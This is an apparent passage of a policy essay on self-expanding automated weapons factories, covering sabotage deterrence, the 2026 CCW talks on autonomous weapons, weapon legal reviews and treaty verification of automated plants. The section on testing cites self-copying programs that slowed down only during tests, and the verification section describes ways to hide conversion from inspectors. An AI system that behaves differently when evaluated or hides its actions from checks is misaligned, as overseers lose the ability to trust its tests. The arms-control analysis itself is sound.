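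His own figures make the last claim doubtful. At the two rocket companies he examines, research and development take 28 to 48 per cent of spending, and administration and sales another 21 to 22 per cent. If AI did all of that for nothing, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold cut, the companies would also have to reduce the remaining costs, including parts, materials and assembly, by a factor of three to five. Some of that saving would come from cheaper design work at their suppliers, as he points out, but the rest would have to come from automating production.

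The leader would still have to find nearly every submarine at once. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine AI speeding up research on undersea sensors tenfold by 2030, so that a century's progress arrives in a decade. This is an illustration rather than a forecast, and none of the security experts they interviewed claimed to know what would happen. But Pimpale expects states that merely fear for their deterrent to build more warheads and rely more on launching at the first warning, which raises the risk of war whether or not the new defences would have worked.

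### Build-ups that states declined

Gubrud's own paper contains a counterexample to the claim that states always build as much as they can. Governments had made about 125,000 nuclear weapons by 1997, but he thought the superpowers could have afforded to make several times more. They didn't because they had no use for them. Japan and Germany could have built nuclear weapons but have preferred to rely on American protection.

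Gubrud could reply that nuclear weapons are a special case. A few hundred can destroy a country, so the next thousand add little, whereas the side with more drones and interceptors usually has an advantage. This seems right, and it suggests that restraint would be harder with conventional weapons. But a government that starts a build-up not only has to pay for the weapons, it also frightens its neighbours and may push them into an alliance against it.

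Governments are often slow to build even the systems they want. By mid-2026, fewer than 3,000 of the 22,320 systems ordered under a Pentagon drone initiative had arrived, according to RUSI, a British defence institute. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on armed forces depends mainly on how well they absorb it. Self-expanding production would remove some of these delays, but officials would still have to approve the first factory.

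There is better evidence that governments would take risks they dislike because of a rival. Altmann and Sauer quote Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, who said in 2016 that the United States wouldn't delegate lethal decisions to machines but might have to think again if a competitor did. Premise 5 uses the same reasoning, and Work would have had a say in the decision.

The argument about trade is the weakest of the five. Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914, while the two Cold War superpowers traded little and never fought each other directly. Dependence on imports can also be a reason for war. Japan attacked the United States in December 1941 after an embargo had cut off most of its oil, and it seized the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies early the next year. A country that could make its own fuel would have had one less reason to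 go to war.

### Sabotage as deterrence

The most obvious response to a rival's factory is to destroy it, but Gubrud says little about this. Mines can't move, and satellites can see the heat from smelters. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base a theory of deterrence, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), on a similar weakness in AI projects. They argue that if one state tries to gain a monopoly on the most powerful AI, its rivals will disable the project, and since every state knows this, none should try.

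"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a ladder of responses that starts with spying and moves through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres. Burying a data centre wouldn't solve the problem, because it could take three to five times as long to build and push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and saboteurs could interfere during construction. The paper also proposes that rivals agree in advance on what each step means, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a war.

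A self-expanding weapons industry would be vulnerable in much the same way at first, when it consists of one or a few sites. Destroying its only chip plant would be enough to stop it from growing. Covert sabotage might be easier than at a normal factory, since fewer workers would be there to notice a machine tool cutting parts slightly wrong.

Later the threat loses force. If an attack destroys a share f of the factories evenly across all types, it sets the industry back by

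delay = doubling time × log₂(1 / (1 − f))

An attack that destroyed 90 per cent of the industry would set it back ten years if it doubled every three years, and a little over three years if it doubled every year. If it doubled every week, it would recover in 23 days, and by then it would also have weapons to defend itself.

A rival that plans to rely on sabotage therefore has to act early, which turns a threat meant to keep the peace into a reason to attack. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises a related objection to MAIM. It argues that if better security makes covert sabotage impossible, only the threat of missiles remains, which would be dangerously unstable.

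States have decided differently in comparable situations. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It held back, China tested a bomb in 1964, and the two countries didn't go to war over it. Israel, however, bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981.

A reactor is also easier to recognise as a threat than a factory that makes machine tools. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to distinguish dangerous AI projects from ordinary consumer services, partly through inspections. But if a weapons build-up starts by expanding its factories, inspectors may find no weapons for years. A rival that attacked during that time might be bombing factories that only make tractors, and waiting for proof might leave it too late to stop the build-up.

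## What the law on autonomous weapons covers

Governments would have less reason to bomb a rival's suspicious factory if a treaty banned what they feared the factory would become. Premise 6 is that no treaty now in force forbids self-sustaining weapons production, or would let other states detect it in time. In its 1986 judgment on American support for rebels in Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice found that a state may arm itself as heavily as it likes unless it has accepted a limit, by treaty or otherwise. The main forum where states might accept a limit on autonomous weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW).

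### How the Geneva talks work

The CCW is a general agreement from 1980 with separate protocols for particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. Binding rules on autonomous weapons would probably take the form of a new protocol. The convention's full title refers to restrictions on the "use" of weapons, and the existing protocols mostly regulate use. The laser protocol, for example, forbids states to use or transfer blinding lasers but not to manufacture them. The protocols come closest to regulating production in a voluntary annex on explosive remnants of war, which recommends quality control and test firing to reduce the number of dud shells, and a fully automated factory could follow those recommendations.

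Member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. In 2023 they told the expert group to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Its last phrase let governments work on the same document whether or not they wanted a treaty.

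By September 2026, 70 of the CCW's 128 parties wanted to start negotiating binding rules, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Under the consensus rule, that majority can't force the move. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), an official of the group accused some states of "weaponizing" the rule to prevent progress. But the rule also keeps the main military powers in the talks, and a treaty written without Russia or the United States wouldn't bind either of them. Russia called the CCW the best possible platform for the subject at a preparatory meeting, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

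### What the experts adopted in September 2026

Like the earlier draft, the adopted definition covers systems that can select and attack targets without a human operator, but it adds that they must be capable of killing. The weapons and other components now only have to be "operating together". *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), by Aurel Sari, points out that earlier drafts required them to be "functionally integrated". A launcher meets the earlier test because the missile can't fire without it, but a military weather station doesn't, because the missile battery can fire without its data.

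The group's chair said the new wording meant the same as the old, but Sari doubts it. He argues that a sensor or computer could now count as part of a weapon system merely because it can help choose a target. On this reading, the definition might cover a factory computer that studied each day's combat footage and sent the drones a new file for recognising tanks. It wouldn't cover a machine that winds motors, which does nothing to find targets.

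The prohibitions mostly apply existing humanitarian law, the rules on how armies may fight. The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 barred states from attacking civilians with autonomous weapons and from using ones that are inherently indiscriminate or cause unnecessary suffering. It also barred attacks whose effects nobody could anticipate and limit. Human Rights Watch reported that the adopted text still restricts systems that can't comply with humanitarian law.

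On human control, the same draft asked states to limit the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a system could make by itself. People had to be able to deactivate the system, or it had to have a self-destruct or similar mechanism. The system could not significantly change its own mission without human intervention. The adopted elements still call for human judgement and control. But according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, which summarises Washington Post reporting, American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text on the last day. They removed the words "predictable" and "reliable", as well as a requirement for people to review military targets that AI had identified. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had argued a few weeks earlier that human control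 wouldn't be meaningful without predictability and reliability.

The December draft also dealt with making and acquiring weapons, and most of those provisions were gone by the end.

| December 2025 draft | What happened in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Humanitarian law applies fully to the development and use of autonomous weapons | The final text dropped references to development |
| States shall refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully | The chair deleted a paragraph that covered manufacturing |
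| States must take the rules into account in design, development and use | The final text dropped references to design and development |
| States should review a weapon's legality while they study, develop, acquire or adopt it | A provision on legal reviews was still there on the last afternoon |

The chair explained on 3 September why the paragraph had been deleted, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Some delegations wouldn't accept the word "shall", which implied a treaty, while "should" risked weakening states' existing obligations. He said future negotiators might return to the subject. Austria, which said the paragraph covered "manufacturing and other issues", regretted losing it, as did Brazil and Belgium. The paragraph was probably a later version of the December provision, since each was the fourth prohibition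 in its draft.

The loss of the December provision matters less for premise 6 than it might seem, because the provision covered only weapons that nobody could use lawfully. It let states keep a few of these for training and developing countermeasures. A government could have made any number of lawful drones in an unattended plant, and let the plant copy itself, without breaking the rule.

Some governments also wanted to keep their industries outside the report's scope. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye said on the final afternoon that nothing in the report affected legitimate research, development and industrial activities. Nobody else spoke when the chair invited further comments. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* notes that the whole set of elements is non-binding.

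### The Review Conference in November

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that it start negotiations. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reported that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on a softer verb, either "develop" or "elaborate" depending on the report. Early on 21 November, the conference gave an expert group two years to produce an instrument. Anews reported that the group will also recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol.

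The United States and Russia, which prefer national guidelines, opposed a binding agreement. Russia had told the preparatory meeting that humanitarian law already applied in full, that it saw no convincing case for preventive restrictions, and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. In September the American delegation had described its main concern as technical. It wanted the text to state legal principles accurately and to mark clearly which provisions weren't law. China supported further rule-making within the CCW if states agreed on the next mandate by consensus.

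The ICRC regretted that the conference hadn't agreed to negotiate a treaty. It wants binding rules that prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people directly, and restrict the rest. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, called the new mandate "watered-down". It wants to ban weapons that target people or that people can't meaningfully control.

Action outside the CCW had more support. In October, 163 states had backed a call in the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, to negotiate an instrument. The committee can decide by majority vote, but its resolutions don't oblige anyone to negotiate. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that nearly 100 countries spoke in favour of negotiating a binding ban at the Review Conference. That number may be lower than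 163 partly because fewer states belong to the CCW than to the General Assembly, and partly because an "instrument" need not be binding.

The reported terms of the mandate do not require the experts to deal with production. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, described the aim as an instrument to regulate the "use" of lethal autonomous weapons.

### Reviewing a weapon that keeps changing

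Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, applies before a weapon is used. It requires states that study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state reviews its own weapons and doesn't have to publish the result. More than 170 states belong to the protocol, but the United States, India, Israel and Türkiye don't. The United States reviews its weapons under its own policy.

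An Article 36 review covers the weapon and its intended use. If two shells are identical, it makes no legal difference whether a worker or a robot filled them. Automated production therefore matters to reviewers mainly when it changes the weapon.

Reviewers have to assume that the weapon in the field is roughly the one they examined. Drone designs in Ukraine can go out of date in weeks, and a factory with its own design software might change them every day. The December draft asked states to review modifications that significantly affect how a weapon selects and attacks targets, or its expected effects. That leaves open what counts as significant, and small changes add up. Suppose each new version of a drone throws fragments 3 per cent farther, and a 10 per cent increase triggers a review. If officials compare each version only with the one before, they will never order a review, even though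 the fragments fly 81 per cent farther after 20 changes. If they compare each version with the last one the lawyers approved, the fourth change triggers a review.

A state could also approve a range of designs in advance. The factory might be allowed to change the frame, battery and radio within set limits, but need a new review to change the warhead, sensors or target-recognition software. It could then switch radio frequencies to escape jamming without waiting for a new legal review. But the enemy will also try to fool the recognition software, so commanders will want to update that quickly too.

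Testing takes time even if the lawyers work quickly. To be 95 per cent confident that a drone misidentifies fewer than one object in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 trials without an error. A factory that changed the software every week would need about 3,000 new trials every week. Simulators could run them cheaply, but the design software might produce drones that do well only in the simulator. Charles Ofria's self-copying programs did something similar when they slowed down only during tests.

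The state might therefore have to review the design software as well as the drones. Sari thinks that under the broad new definition, Article 36 could cover equipment that may contribute to targeting even if it isn't itself a weapon, though he finds it unclear whether states intended this.

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last fully revised in 2023, requires autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Many of them need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service. A variant of an approved weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, missions or targets differ substantially from those of the original, and a system altered by machine learning must be tested again.

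These rules would slow a factory that kept redesigning its weapons, but the deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review if the military need is urgent. Rapid redesign would be most useful in wartime, when a waiver would also be most likely. President Trump ordered an update of the directive in June 2026, but the Pentagon hadn't released it by late September, IANS reported. Other governments would have no right to enforce the new version, whatever it requires.

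### Three test cases

In the first case, an unstaffed factory makes ordinary artillery shells. In the second, a factory redesigns its drones without engineers, but people launch them. In the third, a system both makes and launches its weapons. The cases include only weapons that are lawful in themselves, because some treaties ban particular weapons, such as chemical ones, regardless of how a state makes them.

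| Rule | Shell factory | Factory that redesigns drones | System that makes and launches weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCW elements (non-binding) | Don't apply | Apply if the drones can select their own targets | Apply if the system or its weapons can select targets |
| Article 36 (parties to the protocol) | Requires a review of any new type of shell | Requires a review of the drone, and probably of major changes | Requires the same, and may extend to software that helps with targeting |
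| Directive 3000.09 (United States only) | Doesn't cover unguided shells | May require new approval or testing after a redesign | Would normally require approval before development and before service |
| Humanitarian law on attacks | Binds the gun crew and its commanders | Binds those who plan and launch the attack | Binds the state and the people who set the system going |
| Limits on automating or expanding production | None | None | None |

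The shell factory could double in size every year without breaking any of these rules. Humanitarian law does, however, allow an enemy to attack a munitions plant in wartime. The attacker has to weigh the expected harm to civilians, which would be lower if nobody worked inside.

In the second case, the drone isn't an autonomous weapon system if a pilot steers it by video all the way to the target. But the chair of the expert group said the definition depends on capability. If the factory responds to jamming with software that lets the drone choose a target when the video link fails, the drone falls under the definition, even though soldiers still launch it and no engineer or official decided to make it an autonomous weapon. The December draft's clause against a system changing its own mission might not apply, because the factory made the change. Under Sari's broad reading, the clause could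 apply if the factory's computer counted as part of the weapon system.

The third case falls within the definition if the system or its weapons can select their own targets, but rules written for individual weapons fit it badly. If the system makes 1,000 one-way drones a day and each is allowed one attack, it could carry out 365,000 attacks in a year without any drone exceeding its limit. To have much effect, a cap would have to cover the whole system, including drones it hasn't built yet. Similarly, requiring that people can deactivate the drones wouldn't ensure that they could shut down the factory.

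If an officer picked the target for every launch and the missiles couldn't choose others, even the CCW elements wouldn't apply, though the factory could still mine, build, repair itself and expand without people. The first half of premise 6 therefore looks correct. Existing and proposed rules cover some of what such a system might do with its weapons, but they don't forbid the system itself.

### Why the talks focus on targeting

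One explanation for the law's focus on using autonomous weapons rather than producing them is that the relevant duties in humanitarian law apply to attacks. When an army plans and carries out an attack, it must distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. Mining copper or assembling a motor raises none of these questions. The experts who meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) are also mostly there to discuss humanitarian law, while other treaties deal with arsenals and, in a few cases, provide for factory inspections.

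Critics think the talks leave out too much. *'A moral red line'?* (Rabechault and Zamora) quotes Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, who calls the agenda "very narrow". He objects that it doesn't cover the full range of military AI, particularly software that proposes targets to people, and points out that American forces struck as many as 1,000 targets a day in the war with Iran. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations asks how to ensure that operators use real judgement rather than just approve whatever the machine recommends. Both concerns are well founded, but they are about choosing targets, so adding them to the agenda would still leave out factories.

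The legal explanation accounts for most of the agenda, but it doesn't mean production had to be left out. The CCW's preamble includes ending the arms race among its aims. The ICRC, whose main concern is humanitarian law, proposed in August to ban both developing and using autonomous weapons that target people. The expert group also had a paragraph on manufacturing to consider until the day before the final session. So the omission was partly a political choice. Delegations can raise manufacturing again over the next two years, but the consensus rule lets a single government keep it out.

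## How production itself could be limited and verified

The group that will draft an instrument on autonomous weapons is not required to address production. But governments have limited production through other treaties, and inspectors visited factories under some of them. According to the second half of premise 6, no treaty now in force would let other states detect self-sustaining weapons production in time. Whether a new treaty could do better depends on what it limits and what its inspectors can see.

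Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, sort agreements by the stage of a weapon's life they apply to. Some keep a technology from spreading, some ban making or storing a weapon, some cap the number a state may own, and some restrict how armies use it. A self-expanding factory doesn't fit this scheme well, because its owner might make no weapons for years.

### Four possible limits

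A treaty could limit the weapons a state makes, its capacity to make them, factories that run without people, or factories that copy themselves.

| Limit | Possible rule | Nearest precedent | Easiest way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons made | At most 100,000 attack drones a year | The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which capped the tonnage of battleships | Build factories now and weapons later |
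| Production capacity | A ceiling on the explosives a country can make in a year | The Treaty of Versailles, which let the victors approve Germany's arms factories and restrict their number | Call the factory civilian, or build it abroad |
| Operation without people | A human crew has to start every production run | None for factories | Employ people who do nothing else |
| Self-copying | No site may build all the machinery for another site | None | Divide the machinery between two sites |

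A cap on weapons is the clearest rule, but a cap on production capacity would take effect earlier. Germany got round the Versailles arms limits partly by moving work abroad. The arms maker Krupp worked through the Swedish firm Bofors, and the German army tested tanks and aircraft in the Soviet Union.

Inspectors enforcing a rule against unstaffed factories could estimate the number of workers from the cars in the car park, but they couldn't tell from that number whether the plant needs those workers. FANUC's robot factory has employees, even though it can reportedly run unattended for a month.

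A ban on self-copying factories would require little change today because none exist, but it would be hard to define. The machine-tool industry as a whole already makes machine tools, so a broad definition could cover it. A limit on the closure ratio, the share of its own parts that a factory can make, would depend on whether inspectors counted parts by mass, number or value. It would be more practical to ban a site from making one specific thing, such as the chips for its own controllers, because inspectors can recognise a chip plant more easily than they can audit every part in a factory.

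### What inspectors could see under earlier treaties

The most thorough inspections of civilian industry take place under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997. By 2023, governments had declared 97 former chemical weapons factories, destroyed 74 of them and converted the other 23 to peaceful uses. The treaty also covers ordinary chemical plants, because some industrial chemicals can be made into weapons in a step or two. For example, thiodiglycol is used in ballpoint-pen ink but can also be made into mustard gas.

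Companies that handle significant amounts of such chemicals declare what they make. Inspectors visit some of the plants, where they look at reactors, pipes and storage tanks, compare the records with the declaration, and may take samples to check for banned chemicals. Owners of plants that handle thiodiglycol and similar substances get at least 48 hours' notice. A government can also demand a "challenge inspection" of almost any site in another member state, but none did so in the treaty's first 25 years.

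The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, used a different method, in which inspectors monitored what left a factory. The Soviet factory at Votkinsk had assembled one of the banned missiles, the SS-20, and went on making the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile with a similar first stage. American inspectors lived beside the factory and checked departing vehicles big enough to carry an SS-20 stage, with X-ray equipment for looking inside missile canisters. Soviet inspectors did the same job at a rocket-motor plant in Utah. Neither team entered the workshops. The monitoring continued until 2001.

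Inspectors also had to tell deployed SS-20 missiles from SS-25s. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a detector that did this by measuring neutrons from the warheads. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one, so inspectors could identify a missile without opening it.

The Missile Technology Control Regime, also from 1987, deals directly with production equipment, but it has no inspectors. It is an informal arrangement in which 35 governments use the same list when they decide on export licences. The list includes machines for shaping rocket casings and certain vacuum propellant mixers that hold at least 110 litres. Members agree not to export complete factories for missiles and drones that can carry 500 kg for 300 km. The regime does not stop a country from building the machines itself, as a self-expanding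 factory would.

After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors in Iraq tagged machine tools that could make missile parts, put cameras in workshops and returned to check that nobody had moved the equipment. Iraq obstructed them even though it had lost the war and was under sanctions. A major power would be unlikely to accept such terms voluntarily.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors to visit laboratories. The Soviet Union joined and then expanded its weapons programme behind a nominally civilian organisation, Biopreparat. One of its plants, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, could reportedly have made 300 tonnes of anthrax in about seven months once ordered to mobilise. Fujimoto and Benz write that governments have never agreed on inspections because many companies and agencies are involved, research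 skills have spread around the world, and weapons work overlaps with ordinary biology. Automated factories would raise similar problems.

### Proposals for self-copying technology

Most proposals for limiting self-copying machines come from the debate about nanotechnology in the early 2000s. The physicist Jürgen Altmann wanted governments to examine new military technologies before anyone deployed them. *Nanotechnology and Preventive Arms Control* (Altmann 2005) uses three groups of criteria to judge whether a technology would undermine existing treaties and the laws of war, whether it would make the military situation less stable or start an arms race, and whether it would endanger people, the environment or society. A self-expanding weapons industry would do worst on the stability criteria.

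Altmann's report describes self-copying molecular machines but makes no recommendations about them. It proposes banning certain products, including reusable armed vehicles without a crew and most mobile robots smaller than 20 to 50 cm. The bans would apply from the development stage. For very small missiles, Altmann wanted inspectors to visit production plants as well as military bases.

Altmann's reasons for drawing the limits this way are useful for factories too. He chose the words "without crew" instead of "autonomous" because an inspector can see whether a vehicle has room for a crew, but can't tell from outside whether a person or a computer is steering it. The owner could also secretly make a remote-controlled vehicle autonomous later. Altmann thought checking weapons' software would be far too intrusive for any army to accept.

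Howard's *Nanotechnology and Mass Destruction* (2002) called for an "inner space" treaty to prevent mass destruction with molecular machines. He presented two versions, which he said could not be merged. One would regulate the technology along the lines of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which bans weapons of mass destruction in orbit but permits peaceful activity there. The other would abolish the technology. The Foresight Institute's short notice about the article, published under the same title, objected that a ban on all research at the molecular scale would halt nearly all scientific progress. Altmann called the idea of the treaty "not very convincing".

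Both of Howard's versions deal with physical technology, but neither suits a factory made of ordinary machinery. If the regulatory version applies only to weapons of mass destruction, it's also unclear whether it would cover a million small drones. The disarmament organisation Article 36 (2017) warned of a similar gap for weapons made with nanomaterials, which may not fit the categories in existing treaties.

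The Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, preferred voluntary rules for researchers and companies. *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006) advises against replicators that can evolve or use living things as raw material, and recommends designs that depend on instructions broadcast from outside or on a substance that doesn't occur in nature. The guidelines are modeled on the rules that American biologists adopted for genetic engineering in the 1970s, which many privately funded laboratories followed although they didn't have to.

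The guidelines cover physical machines, but they might not cover a self-expanding weapons factory that kept its design files at a headquarters elsewhere, because they count only devices that carry their own building instructions as autonomous replicators. Jacobstein also opposes treaties on the manufacturing technology, since it has many peaceful uses and strict rules might hold back only the countries that obeyed them. That is a fair objection to a general ban, but a government preparing for war has little reason to follow voluntary rules.

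In a 1997 paper, Gubrud went much further than industry rules. He suggested combining arms control, openness about military forces, limits on what each state could do alone, and collective security, in which states promise to defend one another. His proposal covers physical production because it is about whole military systems. But he expected it to need unprecedented cooperation and to collapse easily if states kept threatening each other. Altmann argued that if only inspections that would cripple an army can contain a technology, national armies can no longer guarantee security, and international institutions will have to take over more of the job.

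The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes a more modest proposal, that a ban on autonomous weapons include measures against the mass conversion of civilian drones into weapons. These could require manufacturers to find out who is placing unusually large orders, or to build drones so that replacing the flight software disables the motors. Such measures would affect physical production and might stop a terrorist group from buying 50,000 quadcopters, but they would do much less against a government that owns the factory.

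Recent calls for "red lines" in AI include self-replication, but only of software. In March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing agreed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched during the UN General Assembly in September 2025, listed autonomous self-replication among its examples and asked governments to agree on limits by the end of 2026.

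A factory could duplicate all its machinery without crossing the Beijing line on copying, provided a technician approved and installed the software in the new plant. The line would matter more if the AI had to install itself. It would also restrict an AI that improved its own code, though not necessarily one that only redesigned drones.

### Why governments keep inspectors out

Inspectors who look closely enough to catch cheating may also learn things that would help their own country win a war. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) explains that the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman consider this the main reason arms control is rare. Neither side can trust the other to comply unless inspectors see enough, but a state may decide that an arms race is safer than letting them see too much.

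In an automated weapons industry, inspectors who confirmed that a chip plant wasn't making missile electronics would also learn where it was and which power line fed it. Their government could use that information to plan an attack. The inspections in Iraq showed that countries can have good reason to fear spying through inspections. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspection teams to eavesdrop on Iraqi security forces.

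Katzke and Futerman also describe work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who argue that arms control for technology with both civilian and military uses works best when inspectors can easily distinguish the military version and when the technology isn't spread throughout the economy. Most of a self-expanding factory's equipment meets neither condition, because the same lathes and furnaces also make tractors and are widely used, but a line that fills warheads with explosive meets both. A treaty might therefore work better if it limited only the stages of production that are specific to weapons.

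The prospects for limiting production are mixed under Scharre and Lamberth's conditions for successful arms control. In their account, success depends on what governments would give up compared with what they fear from the weapon, whether an agreement would be clear, practical and verifiable, and how many states would have to join.

The military value of these systems makes a treaty less likely, since an arsenal that keeps growing during a blockade would be very valuable. The systems also inspire less fear than poison gas did, because a factory doesn't cause a new kind of injury. But states have also restricted weapons to prevent a costly arms race, which was the main motive for the Washington Naval Treaty. That treaty had no inspectors, but a battleship under construction was hard to hide.

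Defining a clear limit is a bigger problem. Scharre and Lamberth find that simple bans such as "no gas" last better than rules with many exceptions, and they compare a ban on all military AI to banning industrialisation in the late 19th century. A general limit on automated factories would be almost as vague. Scharre and Lamberth also recommend that early bans on new weapons focus on what a weapon is for, because technical details change. This advice is hard to apply to a factory because an inspector can't see its purpose.

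Two of their conditions are more encouraging. Complicated rules on making and storing weapons in peacetime are more likely to succeed than rules on how to fight in war. Only a few countries have enough industry to build such a system soon, so an agreement could start with a small group.

Inspection may not have to be perfect either. Katzke and Futerman, who write about a race to build superintelligent AI, illustrate this with a game in which each state gets 10 points if both comply and 1 if neither does. A state that cheats alone gets 2, and the state it deceives gets nothing (their printed table has these two the wrong way round). If p is the chance that the other state complies, then complying is better when

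10p > 2p + (1 − p)

which means whenever p is above one in nine. But if cheating alone were worth 9 points, p would have to be above one in two. If it were worth more than 10, no amount of confidence would be enough. The faster factories grow, the more a secret head start is worth, so a treaty has its best chance with slow growth.

### Inspecting an automated drone plant

Suppose a country declares an unstaffed civilian plant that makes 10,000 delivery drones a day. Each drone weighs 2.5 kg, including 500 grams of aluminium. The plant smelts 20 tonnes of aluminium a day for the drones and for new machinery that doubles the plant's capacity every year. A treaty forbids the plant to make weapons, and inspectors visit every 90 days. The energy and ore figures in this example are typical of real smelters.

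| What inspectors can count | What it tells them | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Smelting should take about 12 megawatts on average, so a much higher reading would mean undeclared production | What the machines make from the metal |
| Ore | 80 to 100 tonnes a day should arrive, and the metal and waste should match it | A 1 per cent error over a year, which is enough metal for 146,000 drones |
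| Chips | Each drone needs one flight computer, so deliveries set a limit on output | Whether the drone will carry a parcel or a bomb |
| Explosives | Any trace would suggest a breach | Warheads that the army attaches somewhere else |
| Finished drones | Monitors at the gate can count and weigh them | Changes made after they leave |

Chips would be the best item for inspectors to count if they came from abroad in numbered boxes. But the more of its own parts the plant makes, the fewer deliveries there are to count. A fully self-sufficient plant with its own mine and solar field would need no regular deliveries, which would protect it from this kind of inspection as well as from a blockade.

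A software update could change much of the rest overnight. A new flight program could make a delivery drone dive at a vehicle. New instructions could switch the machine shop from making machinery to making more drones, or add a bomb release to the frame. Inspectors could check the software's digital fingerprint on each visit without reading the files. But the fingerprint wouldn't show what the software does, and the owner could restore the approved version before each inspection.

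An unstaffed plant also has few people who could report violations. The West learned the scale of Biopreparat's work largely from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, who defected to Britain in 1989. Katzke and Futerman include whistleblowers among the ways to verify an AI treaty. Inspectors at an unstaffed plant would have hardly anyone to interview, and the production records would come from software that the owner controls.

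Explosives production is harder to change quickly. A new filling line needs blast walls, safe distances between buildings and a supply of detonators. These could take months to arrange, and the construction would be visible from above. But an army with large stocks of old ammunition could avoid much of this work. Arming 900,000 drones with half a kilogram of explosive each would take 450 tonnes, about as much as 64,000 ordinary 155 mm artillery shells contain. A treaty would therefore have to cover existing ammunition as well as new production.

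### How much warning remains

If inspections are 90 days apart and the plant switches to attack drones the day after one, it can make 900,000 before the next. The same gap becomes much more dangerous as the plant grows.

| Years of growth | Drones a day | Drones made in 90 days | Gap between visits that keeps the total at 900,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0.9 million | 90 days |
| 2 | 40,000 | 3.6 million | About 22 days |
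| 4 | 160,000 | 14.4 million | Less than 6 days |
| 6 | 640,000 | 57.6 million | 34 hours |

After six years, the plant could make 55 million drones between two visits, enough to kill perhaps a million people on the rough estimate from the war in Ukraine. These figures assume that the army can arm and store the drones as fast as the plant makes them, which would be difficult. They also leave out the delivery drones that the plant has already sold, which the government could seize and convert unless the treaty includes something like Russell's measures.

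Inspectors stationed permanently at the gate, as they were at Votkinsk, would close the gap between visits. Governments would still need time to confirm a report and agree on a response. If that took 30 days, the plant could make 300,000 drones in those 30 days during its first year, or 4.8 million after four years of growth.

Other states would have much more warning of the growth itself, because after four years the smelter would need close to 190 megawatts, along with new buildings and power lines that satellites could photograph. They would know for years that the plant was expanding, but they might have only days or weeks between the switch to weapons and a large arsenal. A treaty that limited only weapons would give them no right to object during those years.

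A limit on expansion would use the longer warning period. For example, each new production line could need a controller that only an international supplier makes, and inspectors could count them. A country could still stockpile the controllers or try to make its own. Governments that want self-sustaining production to survive a blockade would be the least likely to sign.

### Verification research in 2026

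Fujimoto and Benz, of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, want AI researchers to help develop ways to check compliance with arms-control agreements. They point out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts on both sides can repeat, whereas nobody can yet examine an AI model and prove how it will behave. They propose research into which code, training data and records states could safely show each other, and into equipment that reveals tampering. They also want to test whether the computing power behind a military AI system reliably indicates how dangerous it is.

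Computing power would probably be a poor measure for a factory, because a control program can run ten plants almost as easily as one, and the computers might use very little electricity compared with a smelter. A factory should otherwise be easier to verify than an AI model, because it has to consume materials and power.

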